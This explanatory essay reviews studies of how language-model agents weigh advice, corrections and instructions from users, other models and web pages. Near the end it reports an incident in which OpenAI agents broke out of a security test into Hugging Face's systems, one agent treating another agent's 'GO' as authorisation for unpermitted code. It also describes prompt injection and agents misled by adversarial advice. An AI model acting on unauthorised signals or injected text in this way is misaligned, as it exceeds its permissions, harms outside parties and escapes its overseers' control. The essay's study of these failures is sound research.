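| Alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip (correct plan, poor choice by the agent) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

In the currency task, the user wanted two transactions. The plan put both into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it left one out. Among participants who couldn't edit this plan, 80 to 89 per cent said they trusted it to produce a correct outcome, though it never did. Most of those who could edit it didn't fix the problem. Checking the actions didn't help them either, because each action looked reasonable and they received no approval request for the missing one.

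In the trip task, the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, so participants had errors to catch. Checking the agent's actions raised the share of correct results by 17 to 19 percentage points, but more than three quarters of the trips were still wrong. In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and editing it made results worse.

He and colleagues conclude that involving people didn't calibrate their trust, meaning it didn't help them trust good plans and distrust bad ones. Their measure is too strict for one task, a credit card payment. They asked participants whether a plan would lead to a correct outcome, but scored the answers against the quality of the plan. The payment plan had flaws, yet the agent still paid correctly in 78 per cent of the fully automatic runs. Most people who trusted that plan were therefore right about the outcome, but the measure counted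 them as wrong. The currency task doesn't have this problem.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much weaker than current models, so its error rates are out of date. The finding that people have difficulty spotting plausible mistakes may be less outdated, because better models also write more convincing plans.

When participants objected to an action before it happened, they usually specified the action themselves (445 times) rather than giving the agent feedback (91 times). Feedback leaves the agent to decide how to use it, so in those cases the person became the advisor.

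### Measuring how a model responds to advice

The formula for the weight of advice works for a language model as it does for a person. Researchers can also delete the model's first answer from the text it receives, which is impossible with a person, so that the model receives the advice with no record of its own opinion.

Some researchers use "weight" differently, to mean how much a model relies on one advisor compared with another. In experiments described in *Human aversion?* (2025), a model receives predictions from two sources, such as a person and a machine-learning system. The source whose prediction is closer to the model's final answer is counted as having more weight. If the person predicts 60, the machine predicts 80 and the model answers 75, the machine has more weight. This shows which advisor the model relies on more, but not whether it discounts advice, because the model gives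 no answer of its own before seeing the predictions.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, studied choices instead of numerical estimates. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. In each trial, Gemma chose between two latitudes for a city, for example 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. It then read advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 per cent. The advice gave the same answer, gave the opposite answer or had its answer masked. The researchers then asked Gemma for a final choice, either showing or hiding its first answer. They used 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions, and could also measure Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options.

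| Share of trials in which the final choice differed from the first | First answer shown | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Opposing advice | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| All kinds of advice, first answer credited to another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

Gemma stuck to its answer far more when it could see it, but showing the answer made no significant difference when the researchers credited it to another model. The label-switching experiments found a similar effect in people, who favour whichever number they believe is theirs. Simple copying doesn't explain the effect. When the researchers replaced Gemma's correct answer with a wrong one in a task about even numbers, it changed the answer in 74.5 per cent of trials, compared with 8.8 per cent when its real answer was shown.

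### Discounting, over-adopting and tracking accuracy

The same model also gave opposing advice too much weight. Kumaran and colleagues found that when its first answer was hidden, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. Suppose the model is 80 per cent confident and an advisor who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall by 17 points to (0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 63 per cent, and it should keep its answer. A drop 2.58 times as large would leave it at 37 per cent, and it would switch. Advice that agreed with the model had nearly the right effect, at 1.1 times the ideal.

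Gemma switched its answer more often when the opposing advisor's stated accuracy was higher, whether or not it could see its first answer. But when its first answer was hidden, it switched more often than not even if the advisor's accuracy was 50 per cent, no better than a coin toss, unless its initial confidence was above about 77 per cent. People also give some weight to advice they know is useless, though anchoring on a number can't be the reason when there are only two options.

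Whether the model discounted advice or over-adopted it depended on whether its own answer was visible to it. An agent in the middle of a task can usually see its earlier steps, which resembles the condition where the answer was visible. In that condition, the two errors partly offset each other, and the model's confidence after opposing advice was only about 9 points too high on average. If an agent keeps rejecting a correction, a user might start a fresh session to remove its earlier answer, though this could make the agent too easy to persuade.

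GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to visible answers, but all of these models are now old. An agent's stated confidence may not help the user much, either. Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that the confidence models report is more closely related to how committed they are to an answer than to whether it is right.

Telling a model an advisor's accuracy is also easier than having the model infer it from a record. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), eight models saw how an algorithm and a human expert had performed and bet on one of them. In 35 of 48 combinations of model and task, they picked the better performer significantly more often when it was the algorithm. The paper infers that most of the models would choose an algorithm even over a more accurate human, but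 the comparison alone doesn't establish that. A model could pick the better performer 90 per cent of the time when it is the algorithm and 70 per cent of the time when it is the human. That model would favour algorithms but still usually choose correctly.

Newer models have been tested with advice that arrives while they act. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, 24 tasks in which they had to find a safe download, buy the best item without falling for a scam, or choose a code change that repaired a security flaw. With every move, another model that knew the right solution sent suggestions intended either to help or to mislead.

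Without advice, the agents succeeded in about 71 per cent of cases. Helpful advice raised this by 19.9 percentage points and misleading advice lowered it by 40.6. The drop was about twice the gain, but the success rate had less room to rise than to fall. Helpful advice removed about 69 per cent of the failures, and misleading advice removed about 57 per cent of the successes. By this rough comparison, good advice had a slightly larger effect than bad advice, though the agents were still misled too often.

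In a modified version of the experiment, Robinson and colleagues asked the agents to rate each suggested action before seeing its consequences. Every model's average rating was negative for misleading suggestions and positive for helpful ones. The agents could often recognise bad advice, but they didn't reliably use that ability when they acted. The researchers then built a procedure that uses these ratings to decide when an agent should listen to advice. With it, agents given misleading advice performed roughly as well as they did without advice, and agents given good advice kept most of the benefit.

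### When the message is an instruction

When a person corrects an agent, she is often giving an instruction, not evidence. If a traveller tells a booking agent to avoid Frankfurt, the agent should avoid it, even if it has calculated that Frankfurt is cheaper. Giving her instruction only partial weight, as it might with advice, would be disobeying her. If she adds that flights from Frankfurt are always late in October, she is also offering evidence, which the agent can check.

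| Message | Sender | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid Frankfurt | The traveller | Follow it |
| Frankfurt flights are always late in October | The traveller | Weigh it against the flight data |
| Take the Thursday flight because it is cheaper | The traveller | Check the price, and ask her if she is wrong |
| Book the premium fare to continue | A web page | Give it no authority |

An agent can therefore be right to follow one message and wrong to follow another. A researcher who scored how far the agent moved toward what each message said would give the highest score both to an agent that obeys its user and to one that believes everything it reads. Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. An agent that treats such text as an instruction is wrong about who is entitled to direct it, which is a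 different error from misjudging an advisor's accuracy.

*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tested how models respond to people with different standing. Each model played a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated an amount in a client's accounts, such as how much the client should set aside for unpaid bills. Someone then told the model that its estimate was too high or too low, without giving new evidence. The challenger was the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm or the client's chief financial officer. The challengers named no figure that could be put into the formula, so Wang measured how far and in which direction the estimate moved.

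Wang interprets the results using Herbert Simon's theory of authority. In this theory, a subordinate follows a superior's instructions within a "zone of acceptance" without weighing their merits, and judges anything outside it as a proposal. Auditing standards separate giving instructions from making proposals, even for the partner. A partner may direct and review the associate's work, so the associate should take the comment seriously. But the comment isn't evidence about unpaid bills, so the associate should change the estimate only if there is a new reason.

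Across twelve model settings, the agents revised their estimates for the partner, the colleague and the outside reviewer, but in most settings they didn't do so for the client's financial officer. Simon's theory explains why they deferred to the partner, but not to the reviewer, who had no authority over them. The agents may have been responding to whether each person had a stake in the answer. When there was a hint that agreeing would help the associate's career, they revised less and named this as a threat to their independence. Wang doesn't try to explain the models' behaviour, and the cases have no correct estimate, so the experiment can't show whether the revisions made the estimates better or worse.

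Agents don't always resist people with a stake in the outcome, either. Wang cites a study in which an agent assessing sales leads nearly always believed a sales representative with such a stake over the records when the two conflicted. The auditing agents may have been more careful because an auditor's role includes independence from the client.

Agents can also mistake each other's messages for instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Citing OpenAI's report, Robinson and colleagues write that one agent had reasoned that it shouldn't attack an outside company. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the agents' shared message board, and the first agent took this as authorisation and ran code that nobody had permitted. Rating how useful the suggestion was might not have stopped the first agent, because a useful action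 can still be unauthorised.
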